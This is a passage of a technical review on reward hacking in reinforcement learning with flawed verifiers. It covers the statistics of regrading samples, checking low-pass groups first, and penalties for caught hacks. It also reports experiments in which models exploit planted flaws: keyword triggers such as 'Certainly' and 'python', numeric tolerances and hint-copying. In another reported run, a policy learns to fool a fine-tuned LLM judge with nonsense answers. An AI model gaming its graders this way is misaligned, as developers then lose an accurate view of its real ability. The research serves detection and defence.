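Regrading all 8,000 rollouts instead of 1,000 takes eight times as many checks and narrows the interval by less than a third. If the reference checker is expensive, picking one rollout at random from each of many groups is better. A single training batch is usually too small. With the same $\rho$, 256 rollouts at four per problem give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The interval is then ±4.3 points, and the developer would have to pool ten steps to get back to ±1.4.

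Correlation makes the estimated change between two checkpoints more precise when a developer tests both on the same fixed set, because part of the variation between problems cancels. If verdicts on the same problem also correlate at 0.53 across checkpoints, 1,000 problems with one rollout per checkpoint give an interval of ±1.3 points for the change. Two separate samples of that size would give ±1.9.

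### Does the 0.53 measure verifier error?

The estimate of $\rho$ probably measures shared correctness to a large extent. Identifying a grader's errors requires knowing which responses are actually correct, but human annotators labelled only 5,556 of Xin's 199,984 responses, and the estimate doesn't use those labels. According to the paper, it comes from the verdicts of rule-based graders against the gold answers, and these alone can't separate a mistaken rejection from a deserved one. Rollouts of an easy problem mostly pass and rollouts of a hard one mostly fail, so their verdicts would be correlated even under a perfect grader.

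Xin's counts show how strong this effect is. One of the four graders, which ignores differences in spacing and LaTeX commands, accepted 26% of responses. It gave all eight responses the same verdict in 64.8% of groups, compared with the 9% expected if verdicts were independent. Even if every other group had split evenly, the correlation between verdicts within a group would be about 0.48. Shared correctness could therefore account for nearly all of the 0.53.

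Xin acknowledges a related limitation. Even if errors are independent within each problem, pooling problems with different error rates produces a positive correlation, and Xin doesn't try to separate this from genuine dependence between rollouts. The distinction doesn't matter for choosing a sample size, because clustering widens the interval whatever its cause. The correlation does have to match the quantity being estimated, so a developer who wants the rate of disputed acceptances needs the correlation of disputed acceptances, which could be quite different from the correlation of rejections.

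The correlation $\rho$ between rollouts on the same problem could be close to 1 if the disputes come from a few misread gold answers, since the same wrong answer passes every time. It could be near 0 if the model has an exploit that works on any problem and uses it in a random tenth of its responses. With $\rho = 0.9$, 8,000 rollouts are equivalent to 1,100 independent ones, and with $\rho = 0.1$ they are equivalent to 4,700. The developer can measure this effect by resampling whole problems, rather than single rollouts, when computing the interval, but this takes a fair number of problems. Xin's estimate for answers with large numbers was 0 after 29 groups and 0.66 after 243. A sample with one rollout per problem doesn't depend on $\rho$, which is another reason to prefer it.

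### Checking groups with few passes first

A random sample is right for estimating a rate, but it is a poor way to stop an exploit when each strict check is expensive. Li and colleagues studied how to spend a limited number of checks during training. Their strong verifier changes the reward of the hacks it catches, so it isn't a reference checker. In a GRPO group of $K$ responses of which $k$ pass, each pass has the advantage

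$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

In a group of 16, the normalized advantage is 3.75 for a single passing response, 1.68 for each of four and 0.56 for each of twelve. As in the earlier groups of eight, a hack gets the largest advantage when few other responses pass. These groups also take little work to check, because the strong verifier only has to run on the responses that passed.

Li and colleagues propose sorting the groups in a batch by their number of passes. They check every pass in the groups with the fewest, then move up until they have checked a set fraction of all passes, which was a third in the LeetCode runs. They compared this with checking the same fraction but taking the groups in random order. All runs lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint at which about a quarter of rollouts were hacks. Checking low-pass groups first brought hacking close to zero within about ten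 steps in all three pairs of runs. With random order, hacks made up 36% to 52% of rollouts in the last ten steps, compared with 53% in a run without checks.

The low-pass rule used 53% as many strict checks as random order. Both rules check a third of the responses that pass, so the low-pass rule needed fewer checks mostly because it removed hacks that would otherwise have passed. It was also somewhat better at finding hacks from the start. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught one, compared with 44% to 46% for random order. But the rule can fail if it checks too few responses. In two runs where it checked only a tenth of passing responses, hacking rose from about a quarter of rollouts to 40% and 45%.

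### Reversing the update

The reward for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of groups. Let $a$ be the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for an ordinary failure. The obvious choice is to give a caught hack $b$, the same as any other wrong answer. Li and colleagues give it $2b-a$ instead, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. With the usual math rewards of 1 and 0, that is −1. In a group of eight with two hacks and six ordinary failures, the advantages are:

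| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 0, which is $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| −1, which is $2b-a$ | −1.62 | +0.54 |

If caught hacks receive $b$, all eight rewards are equal, so the group pushes the model neither toward the hacks nor away from them. Hacks in unchecked groups still get their full reward. If caught hacks receive $2b-a$ instead, every advantage changes sign, so the group pushes the model away from the exploit as strongly as it would have pushed toward it without regrading.

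When Li and colleagues checked the eight lowest-pass groups at each training step and gave caught hacks a reward of $b$, 46% of late rollouts were hacks. With $2b-a$, 0.04% were, although each figure comes from a single run. Even when every pass was checked, $b$ left 1% to 21% late hacking across three runs, while $2b-a$ left none. One likely reason $b$ falls short is that a response can attempt the exploit and also solve the problem, so it earns the full reward and reinforces the exploit.

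*Verifier Errors in RLVR* leaves the reward unchanged and uses the checked responses to estimate a separate correction, which it adds to each update. The paper proves that this makes wrong responses that the verifier accepts less likely and correct responses more likely, provided the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. Li and colleagues tested an adapted version that did badly, with 65% late hacking, but the original guarantee doesn't cover the adaptation. A developer with an exact grader for every problem could also alternate between that grader and the training verifier.

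It is unclear whether any of this transfers to math answer grading. Li and colleagues used two environments, LeetCode and Countdown-Code. Countdown-Code involves arithmetic, but its main exploit is to overwrite the target number in a solution file. Checking low-pass groups first does fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that models exploited LLM judges only on hard problems. It would work less well against an exploit that is already widespread. If all the responses in a group are hacks, they get the same reward whether or not the strong verifier catches them, so every advantage is zero.

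A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues assume the strong verifier is reliable. If a strict math checker wrongly rejects the only correct answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage goes from about +2.5 to −2.5. This would happen most in groups with low pass rates, since a hard problem often has just one correct rollout. The model could also learn to exploit the strict checker once its verdicts affect the reward, so the developer would need a third grader to monitor the run.

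### Why a targeted sample gives the wrong rate

The outputs checked under a low-pass rule are not a representative sample of accepted outputs. Suppose the training verifier accepts 1,000 rollouts, with 200 in low-pass groups and 800 in other groups. If 30% of the 200 and 2.5% of the 800 are disputed, the true disputed share is 80 of the 1,000, or 8%. A developer who checks all 200 and a random tenth of the 800 will find about 62 disputed acceptances among 280 outputs, or 22%. This figure could also change during training just because the number of low-pass groups changes.

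The standard remedy is to weight each checked output by the inverse of its probability of selection. The 60 disputed acceptances from low-pass groups count once and the two from the other groups count ten times each, which gives 80 again. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a statistics preprint about correcting measurement error with a small audited sample, recommends these weights for non-uniform audits but warns that they become unstable when some selection probabilities are small. If the developer had checked only 1% of the 800, each of the eight checked outputs would count 100 times, and a single disputed one would add 10 points to the estimate. If the rule never checks high-pass groups, weighting cannot recover their rate of disputed acceptances.

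Weights that suit measurement can harm training. Li and colleagues also tried applying inverse-probability weights to the penalty in Countdown-Code, so a caught hack received about −5.9 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed hacking, but held-out accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the low-pass rule, apparently because rare, very large penalties made the updates noisy. A developer who wants to stop an exploit and track its rate can use the low-pass rule for penalties and measure the rate by regrading a separate random sample with one rollout per problem.

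## Controlled training runs with an exact reference checker

Regrading a random sample gives the true rate of wrong acceptances only if the reference checker makes no mistakes. No checker for ordinary math problems is perfect, so a few researchers have trained models on tasks where a short program can compute the right answer. They plant a known flaw in the training verifier and score the same rollouts with an exact grader. Every answer that the verifier accepts and the grader rejects is then a false positive, so the measured false-positive rate is the true rate.

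Egashira and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. Their problems are chains of decimal additions and subtractions, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133, from the open-source problem generator Reasoning Gym. They trained two base models (language models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote 256 rollouts, four for each of 64 new problems. Each run therefore used 32,000 different problems, so memorising answers wouldn't help. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a flawless verifier, which left room for accuracy to move either way.

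After training, each model answered 500 new problems 16 times. The table gives the percentage of responses that were correct, known as pass@1.

| Flaw in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.1 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
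| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the training curves into three kinds. In a delay, true accuracy keeps rising, but more slowly than with a clean verifier. In a plateau, true accuracy stalls well below the level reached with a clean verifier, even though the training reward is very high. In a collapse, true accuracy falls, in their runs to almost zero.

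### Errors that delay learning

The random errors delayed learning, as earlier theory had predicted. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) had shown that the effect of verifier noise depends on Youden's $J$, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is the same quantity as the $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ derived earlier for random errors. Noise mostly slows learning if $J$ is positive, but the model learns the wrong thing if $J$ is negative.

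$J$ is less useful for predicting how much a given error will lower accuracy. It is 0.5 whether a checker accepts half of the wrong answers or rejects half of the correct ones, yet OLMo ended 7 points lower with the false negatives than with the false positives, while Qwen ended 2 points lower with the false positives. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with code, as Gupta and Joshi report them, false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal $J$. OLMo's accuracy with the false negatives is more than 13 points below its clean result, and only a longer run could show whether it would have caught up.

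Random false positives produce a disputed share that looks alarming at first and then falls as the model's accuracy rises. If half of wrong answers pass and a fifth of responses are correct, about two thirds of accepted responses are wrong. With the same verifier, that share would have been about 10% by the time Qwen reached 82% accuracy.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays, even in an extreme case. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both models needed some rewarded responses to learn from. If a verifier rejected every answer in one domain, whatever its language or format, training on that domain would teach the model nothing,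 and its performance there would at best plateau.

### Why a tolerance causes a plateau

With the tolerance flaws, the checker accepts an answer if its relative error is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 accepts answers within 10% of the true sum, and a threshold of 1 accepts any answer between zero and twice the true sum. With either threshold, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and true accuracy levelled off.

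The likely reason is that the verifier came to accept all four rollouts of most problems, which left their advantages at zero. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured this effect directly with a different verifier that checked only whether an explanation named the right decision. Nearly every response passed, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

Surprisingly, making the tolerance ten times tighter raised accuracy by only 2 points for Qwen and 3.5 points for OLMo. This is presumably because both models quickly learned to estimate a sum to within 10%.

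A plateau can also hide lost ability. Before training, OLMo solved 76% to 81% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, depending on the sampling temperature. Training with a clean verifier raised this to 96%, but training with either tolerance lowered it to between 68% and 70%. The tolerance-trained models were more likely than the untrained model to be correct on a single attempt, but they solved fewer problems within 16 attempts.

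### Two keywords with opposite effects

The keyword verifiers accepted any response that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. Egashira and colleagues chose this flaw because other researchers had found that a single token could fool some LLM judges. Both keywords gave the model an easy way to earn full reward, but Qwen ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The difference comes from what else the model writes with each word. "Certainly" can open an ordinary solution, so the model put it at the start and mostly went on reasoning correctly. With "python", the model also wrote the code and made-up outputs described earlier, and training reinforced this whole pattern.

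To test this explanation, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a trigger. They first use the exact grader to compute each response's advantage $A^*$ within its group. Then they average over $S_t$, the set of responses that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Suppose two of the four rollouts in a group are correct. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +0.87, and each wrong one about −0.87. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.87 if it occurs only in the two correct rollouts, 0 if it occurs in one correct and one wrong rollout, and −0.87 if it occurs only in the wrong ones. A positive value therefore means that rollouts with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their group.

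Egashira and colleagues then repeated the keyword experiment on OLMo with three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model, kept the phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | Behaviour after training |
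|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | Uses the phrase at addition steps, usually correctly |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | Solves the problem using the phrase |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | Solves the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and never answers |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. Such a phrase spread along with correct solutions, and once every response contained it, the verifier accepted everything. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the rarer phrase died out and the model trained almost normally, while the more common one ruined the model.

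A phrase that always earns full reward can still die out, plausibly because it competes with correct solving, which is also rewarded. The untrained OLMo got about 16% of its answers right. A phrase that starts in 6% of responses is much less common than correct answers, and once most answers are correct, adding the phrase earns nothing extra. If the phrase starts in 13% of responses, it is almost as common as correct answers and can take over before the model learns to solve most problems.

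In the four examples, the loss of accuracy doesn't follow the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, although Gupta and Joshi say it does. With frequency in percent, the product is −1.7 for "reason step by", which had the worst result, and −0.8 for "let me verify", which had the best. The two phrases with positive products fall in between. It is safer to consider conditional advantage and frequency separately when assessing a flaw. The experiment also had only one run per phrase and no truly rare phrases, so it doesn't show at what frequency a harmful trigger becomes harmless.

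### Planted flaws that stayed small

Some flaws never became full exploits because the model couldn't trigger them reliably. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the flaw only delayed learning. The rate reached about 0.5 with wider intervals, which are easier to hit. Intervals around a length of 300 were also easier to exploit, probably because responses settle at about that length in normal training.

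The outcome also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards the trigger. When the "python" verifier accepted triggered responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't end in collapse. Qwen seemed to be collapsing at first but began to recover after about step 100, so a high false-positive rate in the middle of a run isn't always permanent. At 50%, the model ignored the trigger and trained almost as well as with a clean verifier.

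The starting model can change the outcome. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect. But numeric tolerance harmed it more than it harmed the base models. It collapsed at every threshold tested except 0.0001, where it plateaued. That is the same tolerance as in the symbolic grader that Xin found accepting off-by-one answers. The researchers suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct sums, so rewarding close answers did not push it to improve.

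Otherwise, the same three kinds of curve appeared across three random seeds, two other RL algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, although the larger model trained for only 250 steps. With one of the other algorithms, a tolerance plateau began to decline slightly after about step 200, so a flat curve may not stay flat.

All of these flaws were artificial, and most were easy to trigger. By contrast, nobody planted the errors in Zhang's experiments with leaky code tests. There, the share of wrongly rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. Over 400 steps it stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes rather than producing a new exploit. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so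 the result doesn't rule out growth in larger models or longer runs. Still, the steep curves on decimal sums show what can happen when a flaw is easy to trigger, and they don't predict the effect of a typical flaw.

### A lower error rate that did more harm

A verifier's initial error rate can be misleading. The one-sided tolerance mentioned earlier starts with fewer false positives than the two-sided version, because any wrong answer it accepts would also pass the two-sided version. But its false-positive rate still rose to nearly 1 during training, and the final models were worse, especially OLMo.

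The position of the correct answer within the accepted range probably explains this. For a true sum of 1,043.92 and a tolerance of 10%, the two-sided verifier accepts answers from about 940 to 1,148, so it doesn't reward precision within that range. A model that can only estimate still earns the most reward when its estimates are centered on the correct answer, because that is the middle of the range. The verifier that accepts only overestimates has a range from 1,043.92 to 1,148, which puts the correct answer at the edge. If the model's estimates are centered there, about half of its errors fall below the range and earn nothing. It earns more when they are centered on about 1,096, so this verifier rewards a bias toward overestimating.

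Someone choosing between these two verifiers by their error rates before training would therefore have picked the more harmful one. Checks before a run are still useful, but this limits what developers can conclude from them. Ray argues that developers should stress-test a verifier before using it as a reward, since its reliability can be measured in advance. A stress test could have found either tolerance flaw, and fixing the flaw would have made the comparison unnecessary.

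A developer who knows about a flaw but can't fix it could measure initial frequency and conditional advantage as well as the error rate. Both come from samples of the untrained model, so they can be measured before training if there is an exact grader and a known trigger. The known trigger is the harder requirement to meet, because an audit can measure only the triggers that someone has thought of. Regrading during the run doesn't require a list of triggers.

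### Alternating with the exact grader

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using the exact grader for the reward could repair the training. The flawed verifier set the reward in most steps, and the exact grader replaced it at regular intervals.

For the flaws that had caused plateaus, using the exact grader once every 10 steps was mostly enough to keep accuracy rising, though more slowly. The same schedule only slightly delayed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the exact grader every 2 steps, or for half of all training.

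In most of these runs, the exploit survived the repair, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the exact grader accepts correct solutions that start with "Certainly". Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed verifier accepts them all, so its steps contribute almost nothing and the model learns almost entirely from the exact grader.

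A false-positive rate near 1 therefore can't tell a developer whether the model is failing or recovering. The rate says what happens to the wrong answers but not how many there are. If the verifier accepts everything, then

$$\text{reward gap} = \text{disputed share} = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

With Qwen's final accuracies, this gives a gap of about 31 points for the 10% tolerance, 36 for "Certainly" and 99 for "python". A model that recovered to 85% while still using the trigger would have a gap of 15 points. The false-positive rate would be 100% in all four cases. Developers who plot the false-positive rate should also plot the mean reward under the reference checker, because only that curve shows the recovery.

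The persistent trigger is a risk even after a full recovery. If the developer later stopped using the exact grader, or gave the model harder problems, the flawed verifier would accept every new mistake. Until then, the disputed share would be low only because the model rarely made mistakes.

### When correctness falls as reward rises

In most of the plateau runs, true accuracy rose and then stalled, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows it falling steeply while acceptance rises. In its digit-replacement task, each prompt gives a rule table and six digits, each 1 or 2, and the model must replace each digit with its pair from the table. If the table says 1 → 21 and 2 → 11, the input 122112 becomes 211111212111. The exact grader compares all 12 digits, but the training verifier compares only the last two, so copying the misleading hint in the prompt (such as 122112122211 for this input) earns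 full reward.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last pair. Then they ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each and tested the result on unseen problems:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the training verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
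| Wrong answers among accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Results moved in the same direction for all five training seeds and in a second set of runs with a different fine-tuning mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Each run needed only 320 sampled responses.

This fits the pattern from the decimal sums. Copying the hint was common from the start, at 39% of responses, and always gave a wrong answer, so its conditional advantage must have been negative. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage also led to collapse in OLMo. The paper doesn't show that a model would have found the hint by itself, though, since the fine-tuning taught it to copy.

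Unlike alternation, the same paper's audit correction largely removed the exploit. In one version, an exact check of a random quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, brought correctness to 95.2%, and only 4.4% of responses were still hacks. Alternation rewards correct answers whether or not they contain the trigger, while the correction directly targets accepted responses that are wrong. Hint-copying is also easier to eliminate than the "Certainly" trigger, because a response can't copy the wrong hint as its final answer and still be correct.

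### An exact reference outside mathematics

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses the same design for a different task, in which the model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features of the request determined the decision. The exact grader scores each explanation on whether it names those features and no unnecessary ones. The padding described earlier came from training with a verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision.

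Training against this flawed verifier for 150 steps lowered the true score on held-out policies from 0.731 to 0.667, while the score from the verifier itself was 0.940. Two control runs with the exact grader as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The run with the flawed verifier ended about 0.2 below their average, mostly because it missed the improvement that the control runs made. A developer who compared only its first and last checkpoints would have seen a fall of 0.064 and underestimated the damage.

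The paper also reports more success with checks before training, and presents this as an answer to Egashira and colleagues' negative result. It measures selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Together with a short pilot run and the direction of the verifier's bias, selection error indicated in advance which flaws would be harmful. However, it would not have settled the case of the one-sided tolerance. For a verifier that accepts every correct answer and gives only 0 or 1, selection error is half the false-positive rate, so it too would have favored the one-sided version.

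The amount of harm was hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the experiment in different software with two models of about 4 billion parameters, the flawed verifier overstated the true score in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. But the harm relative to the controls ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The number of trained parameters, numerical precision and training length did not explain the discrepancy. The size of the gap between two graders is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost or failed to gain, even when one of the graders is exact.

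## Math training runs regraded by a second checker

On ordinary math problems, researchers have to compare the training verifier with another imperfect checker. Huang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using GPT-4o to regrade the outputs of several runs, including the one in which the model learned to fool their fine-tuned judge.

### The runs and the regrading

The main runs differ only in the training verifier. All of them train the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems with short gold answers, using batches of 1,024 problems with eight rollouts each. One run uses Math-Verify alone. Two others use the hybrid design, with a small language model as the fallback to Math-Verify. In one hybrid, the fallback is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with no special training as a grader. The other hybrid uses a fine-tuned version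 of the same model.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small judge to stop it from overthinking easy cases. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, had a 32-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each, and had both GPT-4o and the judge grade the responses. They kept the judge's judgments that matched GPT-4o's, removed duplicates, and trained the judge on the remaining 20,000 or so.

At each saved checkpoint, the current model answered 1,000 training problems drawn at random, and GPT-4o graded the answers to monitor the run. The grading prompt contains the problem, the gold answer and the extracted final answer, but not the model's reasoning, so GPT-4o grades only the final answer.

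The training reward and the GPT-4o reward stayed close throughout the run with Math-Verify alone and the run with the off-the-shelf judge. In the run with the fine-tuned judge, they stayed close for about 450 iterations, then the training reward jumped and the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. Accuracy on outside benchmarks also fell, and the run collapsed.

The model was now submitting the near-empty or meaningless answers described earlier. In one published example, the gold answer is a seven-digit number and the model's answer is a long random string. The judge's written reasoning is a copy of that string, followed by the verdict that the answers are equivalent. Such an answer doesn't depend on the problem, so the same trick can earn reward on every problem in a batch, which probably explains why the reward rose so abruptly.

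### How GPT-4o and the rules were combined

Huang and colleagues describe the reference reward in two ways. In the main text, GPT-4o alone judges the sampled responses. In the figure captions, the reward is "judged by combining with GPT-4o", but they never explain the combination. The most natural reading is another hybrid, with Math-Verify first and GPT-4o as the fallback.

The difference matters most for the run with Math-Verify alone. If GPT-4o rechecked only rejected answers, the reference reward could not be lower than the training reward. The close match between the curves would then show that Math-Verify rejected few correct answers, but not whether it accepted wrong ones. If GPT-4o graded every answer, the match is evidence about both kinds of error, although they could partly cancel out.

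For the fine-tuned judge it makes almost no difference. Math-Verify rejects near-empty and meaningless answers, so GPT-4o decides those cases under either reading.

The fine-tuned judge learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, which should have made the two graders agree more than independent ones would. The divergence after iteration 450 is therefore hard to dismiss as a difference in grading style. But any mistake the judge copied from GPT-4o would not show up as a disagreement between them. Large copied mistakes are less likely on ordinary answers, because GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a fixed sample of answers.

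### A run in which the gap stayed small

The revised version of the paper adds a run with xVerify-3B as the fallback, using the same policy model and dataset as before. xVerify-3B is a discriminative judge, so it outputs the verdict directly, while the two judges above are generative and write out their reasoning first.

| Step | Training reward | GPT-4o reward | Reward gap | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
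|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.26% | 43.15% | 0.11 points | 6.9% |
| 250 | 50.83% | 50.47% | 0.36 points | 15.2% |
| 300 | 52.33% | 52.03% | 0.30 points | 18.6% |
| 350 | 53.38% | 53.03% | 0.35 points | 17.2% |
| 400 | 55.51% | 55.16% | 0.35 points | 16.2% |
| 450 | 52.44% | 52.32% | 0.12 points | 19.3% |
| 550 | 55.55% | 55.27% | 0.28 points | 21.7% |

The gap stayed below 0.4 points and did not trend upward. Such small differences suggest that both graders scored the same responses, because two separate samples of 1,000 problems would typically differ by a point or more by chance. The rewards also dip together at step 450, as expected when the model or the sample changes but the grading doesn't.

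Huang and colleagues report only mean rewards, so the share of outputs on which the two checkers disagreed is unknown. But an exploit that spread through the run would almost certainly have widened the gap between the checkers' mean rewards.

Huang and colleagues describe AIME accuracy as rising steadily, but it fell from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400 before recovering. Someone watching only this benchmark might have suspected a problem at step 400, but the regraded rewards showed no sign of one.

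In offline tests, meaningless answers almost never fooled xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge. That doesn't establish that discriminative judges are safe and generative ones aren't, because xVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned judge and trained on about 190,000 examples instead of 20,000. Huang and colleagues also tested general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter generative judge trained by another group. They report no reward hacking with it in the math runs, even though it was fairly easy to fool offline.

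The prompts are another possible cause. The prompt for off-the-shelf judges tells them to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The prompt for the fine-tuned judge adds the original problem but leaves out this instruction. Huang and colleagues don't test the prompt change separately from the fine-tuning, so some of the harm they attribute to fine-tuning may come from the missing instruction. Even with the instruction, the off-the-shelf judge accepted roughly a fifth of meaningless answers in the offline tests.

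The model did not exploit the off-the-shelf judge, possibly because it rarely produced nonsense that would have fooled the judge, so GRPO had too little to reinforce. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' ordinary model almost never reached the judge loopholes. There appears to have been only one run per judge, so luck is hard to rule out.

### Signals that missed the exploit

The fine-tuned judge scored better than the off-the-shelf one before RL training. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% without fine-tuning. The share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. As with Egashira and colleagues' one-sided tolerance, the verifier with the better figures before RL training did more harm.

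These tests treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, so they also give each complete verifier's disputed share before training. The figures below are for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to DeepScaleR problems.

| Training verifier | Disputed share before training | Later gap between training and GPT-4o reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.5% | Stayed small |
| Hybrid with xVerify-3B | 0.8% | Below 0.4 points |
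| Hybrid with the off-the-shelf judge | 1.4% | Stayed small |
| Hybrid with the fine-tuned judge | 1.7% | Opened at about iteration 450 |

The fine-tuned judge comes last, but only by three accepted answers per thousand, a difference too small to have warned anyone of a collapse. The responses were also a competent model's attempts at the problems, so they contained hardly any of the nonsense that the policy later learned to write.

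Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also find that a checker's offline accuracy only roughly predicts how well it works as a reward. In one, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, xVerify was much more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

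Reporting only the best checkpoint's benchmark scores can hide reward hacking. In the first version of Huang and colleagues' paper, the best checkpoint of the run with the fine-tuned judge averaged 58.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for the run that used only Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. Most of this lead came from AMC 2023, a competition set on which the model had a single attempt per problem. The revised paper averages 32 attempts per problem on that set and reports overall averages of 55.6 and 55.0. In both versions, the run with the fine-tuned judge scores slightly higher than the Math-Verify run, even though it ended in collapse.

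Regrading the benchmark answers with GPT-4o doesn't change this. It gave 59.9 to the best checkpoint of the collapsed run and 58.4 to the rules-only run. The answers at that checkpoint were presumably still real attempts, because the model reached its best score before the exploit took over. The benchmark curve over time did show the decline, which a reader looking only at the peak would miss.

A rising benchmark score can also be misleading, at least with Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark problems. Either way, improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

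The first hint of reward hacking in Huang and colleagues' run was a sudden jump in the training reward, which led them to investigate. A jump alone can't prove reward hacking, though, and an exploit that spreads slowly might never cause one.

Developers who use a hybrid verifier can also get a warning of reward hacking without running a second judge, by logging the fraction of rewards that come from the fine-tuned judge. In this run, that fraction must have risen sharply after iteration 450, because Math-Verify had already rejected the meaningless answers that the judge accepted. Huang and colleagues don't report the fraction. Some rise would be normal, because the judge is there to recover correct answers that the rules reject. It is more worrying if Math-Verify accepts fewer answers while the total reward goes up, and that almost certainly happened here too, given how few correct answers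 GPT-4o was finding.

### The same judge on two other datasets

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1, another collection of math problems, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers broader subjects such as physics and finance. The policy model was again Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the models trained on math datasets on six math benchmarks, and those trained on WebInstruct-Verified on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

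| Training data | When the rewards diverged | Score with Math-Verify alone | Score with the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | About iteration 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Step 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | About step 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 3.2 points below the best one trained with Math-Verify alone. The runs lasted 700 steps, so the exploit probably became dominant while the other runs were still improving. General-verifier scored 60.6 in the same setup, so adding a language model to the rules wasn't harmful in itself.

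On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap reached about 20 points, and the model finished slightly below its pre-training score of 36.4. The earlier divergence may be related to how often the judge was used. Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers in that dataset, so many more responses reach the judge, and the model has more chances to find one that the judge wrongly accepts.

These results make it unlikely that the DeepScaleR collapse was a fluke. But all three involve the same judge and policy model, so they are better evidence about that judge than about fine-tuned judges in general. The number of steps before the problem appeared also varies by more than a factor of two, and a developer who stopped checking after 150 steps would have missed it in every run.

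### A final-answer check as the reference checker

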